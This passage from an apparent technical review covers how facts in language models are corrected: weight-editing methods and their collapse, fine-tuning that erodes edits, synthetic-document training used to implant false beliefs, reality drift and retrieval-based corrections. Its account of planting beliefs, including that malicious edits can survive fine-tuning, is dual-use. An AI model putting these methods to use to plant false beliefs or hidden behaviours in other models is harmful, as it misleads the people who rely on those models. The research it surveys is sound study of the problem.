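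Edits can also make a model worse at mathematics. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Ten ROME edits lowered the model's average accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.74 points, and after 100 edits it solved almost none. With AlphaEdit, its accuracy barely fell even after 100 edits.

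AlphaEdit's edits also lasted. After a full run through a standard question set, Llama 3.1 8B still gave 69.49 percent of the corrected answers, but it scored only 8.58 percent on questions that depended on a corrected fact. In the Fendorol example, the model would still give the new limit after many other corrections, but the medication plan would be wrong.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

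A thousand corrections would not keep a general assistant current for long. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. They turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches ordered by date. Before any update, models with seven or eight billion weights answered about 82 percent of the questions incorrectly.

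Each changed fact comes with a direct question, a reworded one, and one in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. A similar, unchanged fact checks for side effects. Some questions require combining two changed facts. For example, if podcasts are named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, an updated model should be able to say who makes the product that podcasts are named after.

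WikiBigEdit also treats a gap filled by a Wikidata volunteer as a change, so it tests adding obscure facts as well as overwriting outdated ones. One question, for example, is about the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian mathematician and poet. Overwriting may be harder than adding, because the model already has an answer.

ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE declined more gradually, its accuracy falling back to the unedited model's level over the first 10,000 edits.

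Two approaches not designed for editing did better. The first was retrieval, in which the team stored every question-answer pair and placed the two closest matches in the model's input. Accuracy was close to perfect on the direct questions, as expected, since the stored text contained the same questions with their answers. It was 78.64 percent on reworded questions and 66.16 percent on those in a character's voice. Retrieval at most doubled the time per answer. It hardly helped with questions that needed two facts, because the search found both only 10 percent of the time.

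The other was fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, after which accuracy fell to its starting level or below. Blending each new version of the added weights with the previous one largely fixed the forgetting. The blended version learned more slowly at first but kept learning new facts through all eight batches, and training on later batches sometimes improved its recall of earlier ones.

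### Why the model breaks down

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations for the collapse, and they are hard to reconcile. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, begin with the weight matrix itself. Any matrix $W$ splits into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The team rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B from only the strongest parts. Parts making up 5 percent of the total strength recovered about 62.6 percent of the model's performance on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The team then added random noise of the same overall size to different groups of input directions. The noise badly damaged performance when added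 to the strongest group but had little effect when added to the weakest groups.

They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds and tracked the strongest directions. The model still worked up to about round 10, after which its performance began to fall. By round 20 it had collapsed, and the strongest directions had turned almost at right angles to their original positions. But performance was already falling when the overall measure of the strong parts dropped sharply, after about round 15, so the drift could be partly a symptom of the decline.

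Better evidence comes from a remedy the team built on the idea, named REVIVE. It writes each planned change in terms of the original directions,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

and deletes every term in which either direction belongs to the strongest group. What remains goes into the weights. With this filter, MEMIT reached a success score of 83.45 percent on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, on a question set where it otherwise broke down quickly. Protecting the strong directions prevented most of the collapse, which is what one would expect if damage to them causes it.

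Ren and colleagues look at the signals inside the network instead of the weights. These signals vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For a direction $k$, the team divides the change that an edit causes, $c_k$, by the signal's usual size in that direction:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of text samples, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual size of the signal. A change of 0.01 is trivial when the signal is usually around 10, since $R_k$ is then only 0.001. But the same change is ten times the size of the signal the later layers normally receive if that signal is usually around 0.001. If successive edits all change the signal in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

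So one paper locates the danger in the strongest directions and the other in the weakest. They describe different objects, weights and signals, so both could be partly right. But REVIVE steers edits into the weak directions of the weights, and Zhang and colleagues found noise there almost harmless. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume the weak directions carry anything meaningful. If those directions carry nothing, a large relative change in them may not matter.

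Their evidence is also weaker. For ROME and MEMIT, scores fell as $R_k$ rose, but both would change with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant relationship. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and for now the account based on strong directions is better supported.

### Editors that survive long runs

A newer group of editors does not collapse after a thousand edits, or after a hundred thousand. It includes RLEdit and UltraEdit, and its members share a step that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call lifelong normalization. For each edit, the software records the input to the chosen layer and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. It joins the two into one list of numbers $z$ and rescales it:

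$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{s_t}$$

The mean $m_t$ and the standard deviation $s_t$ cover all the edits made so far, and the software updates them with each new batch. It then looks for a weight change $\Delta$ that produces the desired outputs without being large:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta H - V \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

$H$ holds the inputs for the batch, $V$ the desired changes in output, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size.

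Subtracting the mean matters because gradients from different edits have a component in common. For instance, every correction might push the model towards short factual answers as well as towards its own fact. Pushes of size $a$ from 10,000 edits add up to $10{,}000a$ if they are all in the same direction, but only to $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,a$, or $100a$, if they are at right angles to one another. Normalization removes much of the common component and leaves what is specific to each fact.

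Ma and colleagues argue that the process then stabilizes itself. Small, nearly independent changes barely alter the model, so the running averages stay accurate, which keeps the next changes small and independent. This would explain their odd finding that these editors did better on the second half of a long run when they had also made the first half. Their own editor, StableEdit, uses this effect by making some practice edits first. It also accounts for how the gradient's components vary together, not only how much each one varies.

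StableEdit and UltraEdit did far better than the older methods. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, Mistral 7B scored 74.54 percent on direct questions with StableEdit and 71.78 percent with UltraEdit, compared with 39.14 percent before editing. On reworded questions, StableEdit scored 67.80 percent. Each edit took about a tenth of a second on Llama 3 8B, compared with six seconds for AlphaEdit. Scores on five GLUE tasks stayed close to the original through 30,000 edits. The failure at 1,000 edits that Yang and colleagues reported therefore applies to the six methods they tested, not to editing in general.

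The new scores are hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues count matching words, and they concede that such measures may not fully capture whether an edit has worked. The marking looks lenient, because an unedited model scores 39 percent here, while Thede and colleagues counted about 82 percent of the WikiBigEdit questions as unsolved by models of this size. The score for unrelated facts also rose, from 41.62 to 56.49 percent, although a perfectly contained edit would have left it unchanged. Perhaps the model learned the style of Wikidata answers, which would help it with both edited and unedited facts.

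RLEdit and UltraEdit are also the two editors in which Gu and colleagues found surface compliance. Models edited with them write the new answer but often fail to pick it from a list, so a stable edit can still be shallow. GLUE mostly tests sentence classification, so a steady score doesn't show whether a model can still write a coherent page or solve a mathematics problem.

The theory also has weak points. Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit to show how much depends on it, and they describe the result as a dramatic collapse. But the scores without normalization are within 0.03 points of the unedited model's on all five measures, which means the edits had become too small to have any effect, not that the model had collapsed. A fairer test would have increased the step size to compensate.

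The proof also assumes that the gradients drift more and more slowly as edits accumulate. The team supports this by showing that the running averages settle down, but an average over a growing number of samples moves less with each new one almost regardless of the data.

### Fine-tuning after the edit

Developers fine-tune their models again to improve them, and customers do so to adapt a model to their own work. The new training data usually have nothing to do with the facts that somebody edited earlier. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested what happens to those facts in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. Besides comparing total scores, they counted the individual edits that stopped working, a measure they call the edit flip ratio:

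$$\mathrm{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

The ratio is useful because totals can hide losses. If fine-tuning breaks ten edits and makes ten failed ones work, the total stays the same but the ratio changes. Fine-tuning does sometimes make failed edits work. When asked for an actress's mother tongue, one edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English", the intended answer, afterward. The team suspects that edits in the same batch had been blocking one another.

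In most cases fine-tuning weakened the edits, but the amount varied enormously. These scores come from 1,000 edits to question-answering facts, followed by training on commonsense reasoning questions:

| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
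| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, barely affected MEMIT's edits in GPT-J and slightly improved the score in GPT2-XL, but it cut AlphaEdit's score in Llama 2 by almost 69 points. The remaining score may not reflect any surviving edits, since Ma and colleagues measured scores of 27 to 44 percent for unedited models on the same kind of question. Scores generally fell further when a model had more edits. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA reduced the score from 96.63 to 66.52 percent.

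The highest flip ratio was 25.27 percent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J after LoRA. The success score in that case fell by almost 40 points, more than those flips could cause if both measures counted only whole answers, so the success score probably includes partly correct answers.

AlphaEdit's weakness may come from how it protects other facts, which is by placing edits in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions because doing so does not raise the training loss. This explanation is incomplete, because gradient descent changes a weight matrix mainly along the directions its inputs use, so training text that never used AlphaEdit's directions would leave them largely unchanged. Either the fine-tuning text does use them, or changes in earlier layers alter Fendorol's key until it no longer matches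 the edit.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edited facts fade faster than facts a model learned in its original training. Working mainly with GPT-2 XL, they edited 50 facts and compared them with 100 unedited facts that the model already recalled with high confidence. Then they fine-tuned the model on web text, factual sentences, film reviews or instructions, after removing any text that shared key words with the tested facts.

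Edited facts faded more than original ones during fine-tuning. Editing had already reduced the share of original facts the model retained to about 80 percent, and that share was the same after fine-tuning. Among the edited facts, those inserted with ROME and MEMIT faded most in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data consisted of factual sentences similar in form to the edits.

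Original facts lasted longer than edits, even though the model was more confident in the edits at first. Right after a ROME edit, the model gave the planted answer a probability above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the right answer to a question about an original fact. Wen and Zhang think original facts last longer because a model learns them from many different sentences and spreads them over many layers, while an edit comes from one phrasing and sits in one place.

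Leaving the edited layer out of later training may help edits last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edits survived as well as original facts when later training changed only the layers after the fortieth. They survived worst when the training centred on the edited layer. However, a model with frozen layers learns less from new training, and protecting many edits this way could mean freezing most of the network.

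By contrast, Cheng and colleagues report that in Llama 2, training only the unedited layers destroys more edits than training every layer. Their comparison looks unreliable because it gives scores of 98 and 90.55 percent for all-layer training, while the corresponding Llama 2 scores in the paper's main results lie between 48 and 66 percent. The two higher scores exactly match those for GPT2-XL. If Llama 2's own scores are used instead, training some of the layers does about as much damage as training all of them.

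Developers should repeat the edit tests after every round of fine-tuning. The same caution applies to malicious edits, because ordinary fine-tuning may not remove them from a downloaded model.

### The old fact underneath

When an edit fades, the model may switch to a third answer instead of returning to the original. Wen and Zhang followed one ROME edit that changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, giving "Apple" a probability of 99.2 percent. After two passes through the new training text, the leading answer was "Intel", at 24.7 percent, and neither Apple nor Microsoft was among the top three. Most faded edits similarly shifted to a related but wrong term. Cheng and colleagues found that an engraver's place of work, which an edit had changed from Paris to Philadelphia, later became London, though in another of their examples the original answer returned. An assistant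 whose Fendorol edit has faded might therefore give the limit as 30 mg, which no regulator ever set.

Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge, but their evidence shows only that the edited model is unlikely to give the old answer to a plain question. This would be equally well explained if the edit had suppressed the fact, meaning that the weights still favour the old answer but the edit outweighs them. An edit replaces a fact if nothing in the weights favours the old answer any longer.

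A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters. Say that the model chooses between two answers by comparing their scores, $s_{20}$ for "20 mg" and $s_{40}$ for "40 mg":

$$P(\text{20 mg}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{20} - s_{40})}}$$

Suppose the old fact contributes 5 points to "40 mg" and the edit contributes 8 to "20 mg". The model then gives the new limit 95 percent of the time. If a user pastes in an old leaflet that adds 4 points to "40 mg", the old answer has 9 points to the new answer's 8, and the model gives the new limit only 27 percent of the time. If the edit had replaced the old fact, "40 mg" would have only the leaflet's 4 points, and the model would still say 20 mg 98 percent of the time. Asking the question without the leaflet hardly distinguishes the two cases, because the model gives the new answer almost every time in both.

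Gu and colleagues' results suggest that AlphaEdit suppresses the old answer rather than erasing it, because their edited model almost always stopped giving the new answer when the prompt contained text supporting the old one. Some of that drop could come from the model's ordinary tendency to follow the prompt, since the unedited model also chose the new answer less often when given such text. Hochman and colleagues found second routes to the same fact, which also suggests suppression, because an edit along one route could leave the other intact.

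Suppression may be good enough for correcting a dose limit if users rarely paste in old leaflets, but not for removing dangerous or private information, because someone will go looking for it.

Reasoning models may return to the old fact on their own. Ren and colleagues found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word and then revert to the outdated fact in its written reasoning, sometimes inventing a plausible explanation to reconcile the two. A longer answer gives the old fact more chances to reappear. An edit calculated to control the first few words after "The maximum daily dose of Fendorol is" may have little influence a page later, when the model checks its work.

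The developer may also want the old fact back, for example because the regulator withdraws the new limit or the edit turns out to be wrong. A sequence of edits adds up as

$$W_T = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T$$

so a developer who has saved $\Delta_1$ can subtract it. That reverses a single edit exactly. After many edits it is only approximate, because the software calculated every later change with the first one in place. The cleaner way is to reload the original weights $W_0$ and recalculate the edits that are still wanted. This requires the developer to have kept the original weights and a list of every correction, and someone who has only downloaded the edited model has neither.

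## Training a correction in with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a correction through many different texts, the way the model learned facts in its original training, whereas most weight edits use a single sentence. Another model writes thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and the developer trains the first model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Researchers mostly use the method to give models false beliefs for experiments, but it can also be used with true claims.

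### From one claim to 40,000 documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a method that other teams have since adopted. It begins with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For Fendorol, these would explain that the regulator halved the limit after reports of liver damage, the manufacturer reprinted its leaflet and hospitals changed their charts. The documents can then include the reason for the change, which a weight edit usually leaves out.

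A language model then lists kinds of documents, such as news reports and textbook chapters, comes up with ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises each one once. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They fine-tuned the model on this mixture with LoRA, using next-token prediction as in the original training.

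Each synthetic document starts with a short marker $m$, and the loss covers only the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that come after it:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model learns what tends to follow the marker but not to write the marker itself. Without the marker and the web pages, models mentioned the new claim where it didn't belong. One model, trained on documents about the drug Relyvrio, brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding both made this less common but did not stop it.

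The documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim plainly. Training on paraphrases of the description was enough for models to answer direct questions, but they used the claim in related tasks much more often after training on many different documents.

The apparent authority of the documents made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced invented experts with real institutions, then removed both, and got about the same results. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. For all but the most absurd claims, the training worked about as well as before, although the model could recognise the notice when asked about it. In this kind of training, then, true claims have no built-in advantage over false ones, and a regulator's announcement may have no more effect than a forum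 post that repeats the same claim.

### How deep the new belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the original training. They tested 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and some were about earlier events. Others were subtle technical errors, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were egregious, for instance that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

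The team compared document training with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and used the best one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit.

To measure generality, they gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models generally used the false claim, unless it was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even when the team gave it many more rewordings of each fact. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit's designers built it for short facts, not multi-paragraph stories. But most real corrections also have consequences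 that a short fact leaves out.

Prompting held up worse than document training under pressure. The team told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it and defended it with details from the invented world. Longer reasoning rarely undid the training either. In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, at most 10 percent of reasoning chains switched between the false claim and the truth. The edited reasoning models that Ren and colleagues tested, by contrast, could drift back to the old fact on their own.

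The team measured the third part of belief depth, internal representation, with probes that separate true statements from false ones. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20 false and 20 true claims together. The team trained a probe on 59 topics, including some the model had not been trained on, and tested it on the sixtieth. This probe identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the claims the probe identified, because the probe may have been detecting the style of the documents, which used words of surprise unusually often.

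Claims that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. On most measures, a claim's probability under the untrained model explained roughly 60 percent of the variation in how well training worked.

Other researchers have found that this kind of training generalises less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their sentiment on directly related questions, but not on tangential ones, and did not change their behaviour in practical tasks. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report a similar problem from their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.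 Their models recalled the new facts when asked but often did not use them in tasks. Writing documents about situations close to the task, such as programming documents for a programming test, helped. A developer could therefore include medication plans among the Fendorol documents, but could cover only the uses it had thought of in advance.

### Replacing a falsehood with the truth

Nearly all these experiments planted falsehoods, whereas a correction has to remove one. The robustness tests may understate how well a true correction would hold up, because a true claim fits with the rest of what the model knows and an opponent in a debate has only outdated evidence to use against it. But Hase and colleagues' point that it is easier to plant falsehoods than to repair mistakes may also apply here.

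How plausible the claim already is to the model seems to matter most, whether or not the claim is true. Fendorol's new limit should be fairly easy to teach, because regulators do revise doses. A mistake repeated thousands of times in the training data would be harder to correct, because the truth would then be as implausible to the model as the inverse cube law was.

The good results for events after the cutoff are also weaker evidence than they appear. For those tests, Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, such as the fall of Syria's Assad government, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. The original model already treated these false claims as likely. A real correction more often has to teach the model that something unexpected did happen.

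The documents can introduce new errors. One model, trained to believe in a fictional pattern in financial markets, designed a trading system around research by "Dr. Elena Marconi", who existed only in the synthetic documents. In another case, the generating model reused the name "Sarah Chen" so often that Højmark and Scheurer once counted 439,000 mentions of it across their documents. Documents that cited invented doctors and trials would teach a medical assistant several new falsehoods while correcting one. The developer would have to restrict the documents to what the regulator published, which would limit the variety that makes the method work.

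### Twenty facts, one after another

Fine-tuning on new material can make a model worse at things it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B. They trained a LoRA add-on for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next. For each fact, they used either one statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Both options used far less text than Slocum and colleagues did.

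One invented fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. Strict marking gave credit only for answering the question correctly, for instance by saying that a Zorvathine container would not stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient marking also gave credit for just stating the fact. After training on a repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one, so the models could often recite a fact they could not use. Training on varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points.

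The difference was much larger after the models had been trained on all twenty facts. Under strict marking, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten more, varying the training data for each part separately. These are the strict scores for the original fact at the end:

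| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used to teach the original fact made no clear difference to its score, but switching the later facts to varied examples raised that score by an average of 37.6 points. A developer who teaches the Fendorol correction carefully can therefore still lose it if a later correction about another drug is taught without varied examples.

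Some of the benefit of varied examples may come from a smaller total change to the weights. Training 24 times on one sentence changes the weights more than training once on each of 24 different examples, probably because the repeated updates push in the same direction. O'Neill and colleagues also tried forcing the add-ons to use separate input directions, but this made little difference. Scores on the harder questions were 46.7 percent with the constraint and 44.4 percent without it, and the directions had hardly overlapped to begin with.

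Even the better method, training with varied examples, damaged the model. Teaching it twenty facts this way lowered its score on 100 questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and formatting from 81.0 to 62.3 percent, and a company would not deploy a model after such a large drop.

### Why forgetting need not mean erasure

A model can lose the ability to answer questions about a fact while its weights still carry traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability $\ell$ that the model gave to a standard sentence stating each fact. They measured how much of the original gain was left after the last write:

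$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{written}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the whole gain survived, and 0 means that none did. For example, if training raised a sentence's log-probability from −60 to −20 and later writes lowered it to −32.4, the value would be 0.69.

That was the median in 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In 68.8 percent of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were displacing older ones in its answers. If a later correction about another drug made "50 mg" the most likely reply to any question about doses, the assistant would give the wrong limit for Fendorol, even if it still assigned a fairly high probability to the sentence stating the right limit.

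The models could also still use facts in the prompt. When O'Neill and colleagues put each of the twenty facts back into the prompt of a model trained on varied examples, the model got 77.4 percent of the application and reasoning questions right, even though it had lost some general ability.

This evidence is indirect, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They tracked a single sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. Training on many invented statements might also make the model assign a higher probability to other statements of the same kind. Still, the result fits with a study they cite by Holmov and others, in which masking less than 10 percent of the edited weights undid more than 70 percent of ROME and MEMIT edits.

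### Neighbouring beliefs and made-up drugs

Training on one claim should change the beliefs that depend on it and leave the others unchanged. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* suggests that doing both is hard. In a 3-billion-weight model, the documents about cakes raised the probe's score for related statements by 0.27, but training on false claims also shifted the scores of statements that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-weight model left unrelated beliefs mostly intact but updated the related ones in only one of three experiments. Scores that started out extreme moved most, usually towards the middle. However, a score near 1 has almost no room to rise, so this doesn't show that confident beliefs are especially fragile.

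Document training can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this "reality drift". They asked models whether items such as tavoxidine, a drug they had made up, were real or fictional, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing hidden behaviours such as self-promotion. The probability it gave that Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3 to 53 percent, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1 to 55 percent.

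A medical assistant with this problem might correctly give the new limit for Fendorol and then recommend a dose of a drug that doesn't exist. The order of training appears to be a large part of the cause. When Nutter and colleagues trained a model on such documents before teaching it to follow instructions, it gave made-up things only 5 points more credit than a comparison model did.

Højmark and Scheurer found that after document training, gpt-oss-120b no longer stopped reliably, so 2 to 10 percent of its answers ended with random tokens or text resembling its training documents. Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. In further tests, document training also reduced general ability.

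### Grafting and self-distillation

The marker used by Slocum and colleagues also reduces reality drift. In one of Nutter and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the credit given to made-up things from 58.8 to 27.7 percent. But across their models, it also weakened the intended behaviour by about 13 points on average. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the marker because they wanted the model to use the new facts more readily. A developer correcting a dose has to find a setting at which the model applies the new limit without mentioning it everywhere.

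Nutter and colleagues propose another remedy, which they call grafting. Most assistants begin as a base model trained on general text, which the developer then trains to follow instructions and hold conversations. Grafting trains the documents into the base model, takes the resulting change in weights $\Delta$, and adds it to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta_{\text{base}}$$

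They compared the two approaches on five false claims in Qwen3-14B:

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and made-up things | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Documents trained into the assistant | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The last column is the average of $|2P - 1|$ over many pairs of options, where $P$ is the probability of preferring one option to the other. A model that chose at random would score 0, and one that always made the same choice within each pair would score 100. Grafting produced a somewhat weaker belief, but this does not explain why it did less damage. An assistant whose document training stopped early, at a belief score of 84.2, still had a general ability of only 66.3.

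In another model family, one graft also worked on every later version built from the same base. A developer could therefore reuse a correction after new rounds of instruction training, though presumably not on a new base model.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, change the training process itself. They use two copies of the same model. The teacher sees a question $x$ and a worked example $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's, reducing the difference between the two distributions:

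$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

For Fendorol, the example might be an answer based on the regulator's notice. The student would learn to answer as the teacher does, without seeing the notice. This should cause less forgetting because the student trains on its own text and the teacher stays close to the original model. In a test of tool use, the teacher's distance from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that self-distillation causes less forgetting, because it changes a small part of what the model has learned, while ordinary fine-tuning suppresses old solutions that conflict with the new task.

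Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation taught new skills and facts better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting. The facts were about real natural disasters in 2025 that the model had not seen in training. O'Neill and colleagues got a less favourable result with similar methods. After being taught twenty facts, models that learned from their own answers scored 27 to 31 percent on earlier facts, compared with 46 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples.

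The kind of fact may explain the difference. Nothing the model had learned contradicted the 2025 disasters, but many of O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts conflicted with its existing knowledge. All the earlier writes had also damaged their teacher model. A correction such as Fendorol's falls in between, since it is true but contradicts the model's existing answers.

Developers can also train a model once to accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt, which avoids a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*

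### What one correction costs

The documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with a cheaper model. A plausible claim may need only 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Højmark and Scheurer used about 9,600 longer documents, which came to almost the same number of tokens.

The computing cost can be estimated from the size of the model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the web pages are as long as the synthetic documents, one pass over 40 million tokens with a 70-billion-weight model requires

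$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 12 hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $35, and a model ten times as large would cost about $350.

Checking the result is likely to cost more than the documents and computing combined. The developer has to test the corrected fact in several phrasings and in tasks that depend on it, then check earlier corrections, general ability, answers about made-up drugs, and safety behaviour. If two people spend three days on this at $100 an hour each, it costs $4,800, about forty times as much as the documents and computing.

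Most of that checking is needed once per release rather than once per fact, so it makes sense to group corrections. Grouping also avoids the damage from writing facts one after another. Slocum and colleagues trained 40 claims into one small model together. At the prices above, a batch of 40 would cost about $235 per correction, if checking the whole batch took no longer than checking one. But an urgent correction would have to wait for the rest of the batch. Until the new version was ready, the assistant would keep telling patients that the limit for Fendorol was 40 mg.

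## Correcting through instructions and retrieved documents

A developer can put the correction in the model's input instead of changing its weights. For Fendorol, the developer could add the new limit to the system prompt or use retrieval to supply the regulator's notice. A model computes every answer from both its weights and its input, so either change takes effect on the next question.

### How input competes with memory

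Attention carries the correction from the input to the answer. When the model is about to write the dose, it compares a list of numbers for its current position, the query $q$, with a key $k_j$ for each earlier token. It then adds up the tokens' values $v_j$ in proportion to the match. Leaving out a scaling factor, the calculation is

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

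If "20 mg" in the notice is a good match, it gets a large share $a_j$ and becomes a more likely answer. The MLPs still raise the probability of "40 mg", so text in the input can suppress the old fact but not remove it.

Some attention heads, the units that carry out this calculation, mainly pass on information from the context, while others mainly pass on what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so strengthening one head is an unreliable way to make a model rely on retrieved documents.

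The correction disappears when the conversation ends, so the developer has to supply the text again each time. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, classifies the signals that a model computes from its input as short-term memory, which doesn't necessarily carry over to the next conversation, whereas weight edits can. The correction is also easy to withdraw, because deleting the text restores the model's old behaviour exactly.

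### A line in the system prompt

The quickest way to correct a model is through its system prompt, but space there is limited. At 50 tokens each, 10,000 corrections would take 500,000 tokens and add $2 to every request at Claude Opus 5.5's input price, before any discount for cached text. The half a million changes in WikiBigEdit would add about $100 per request, if a model could accept that much text.

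Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, using constraints that people had given to real chatbots, such as avoiding all pronouns. Between the first turn and the last, the share of replies that obeyed the user's constraints fell on average by 26 percent with a single constraint, 38 percent with three set at the start, and 63 percent with three added one at a time. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, obeyed all three in fewer than 60 percent of its final replies.

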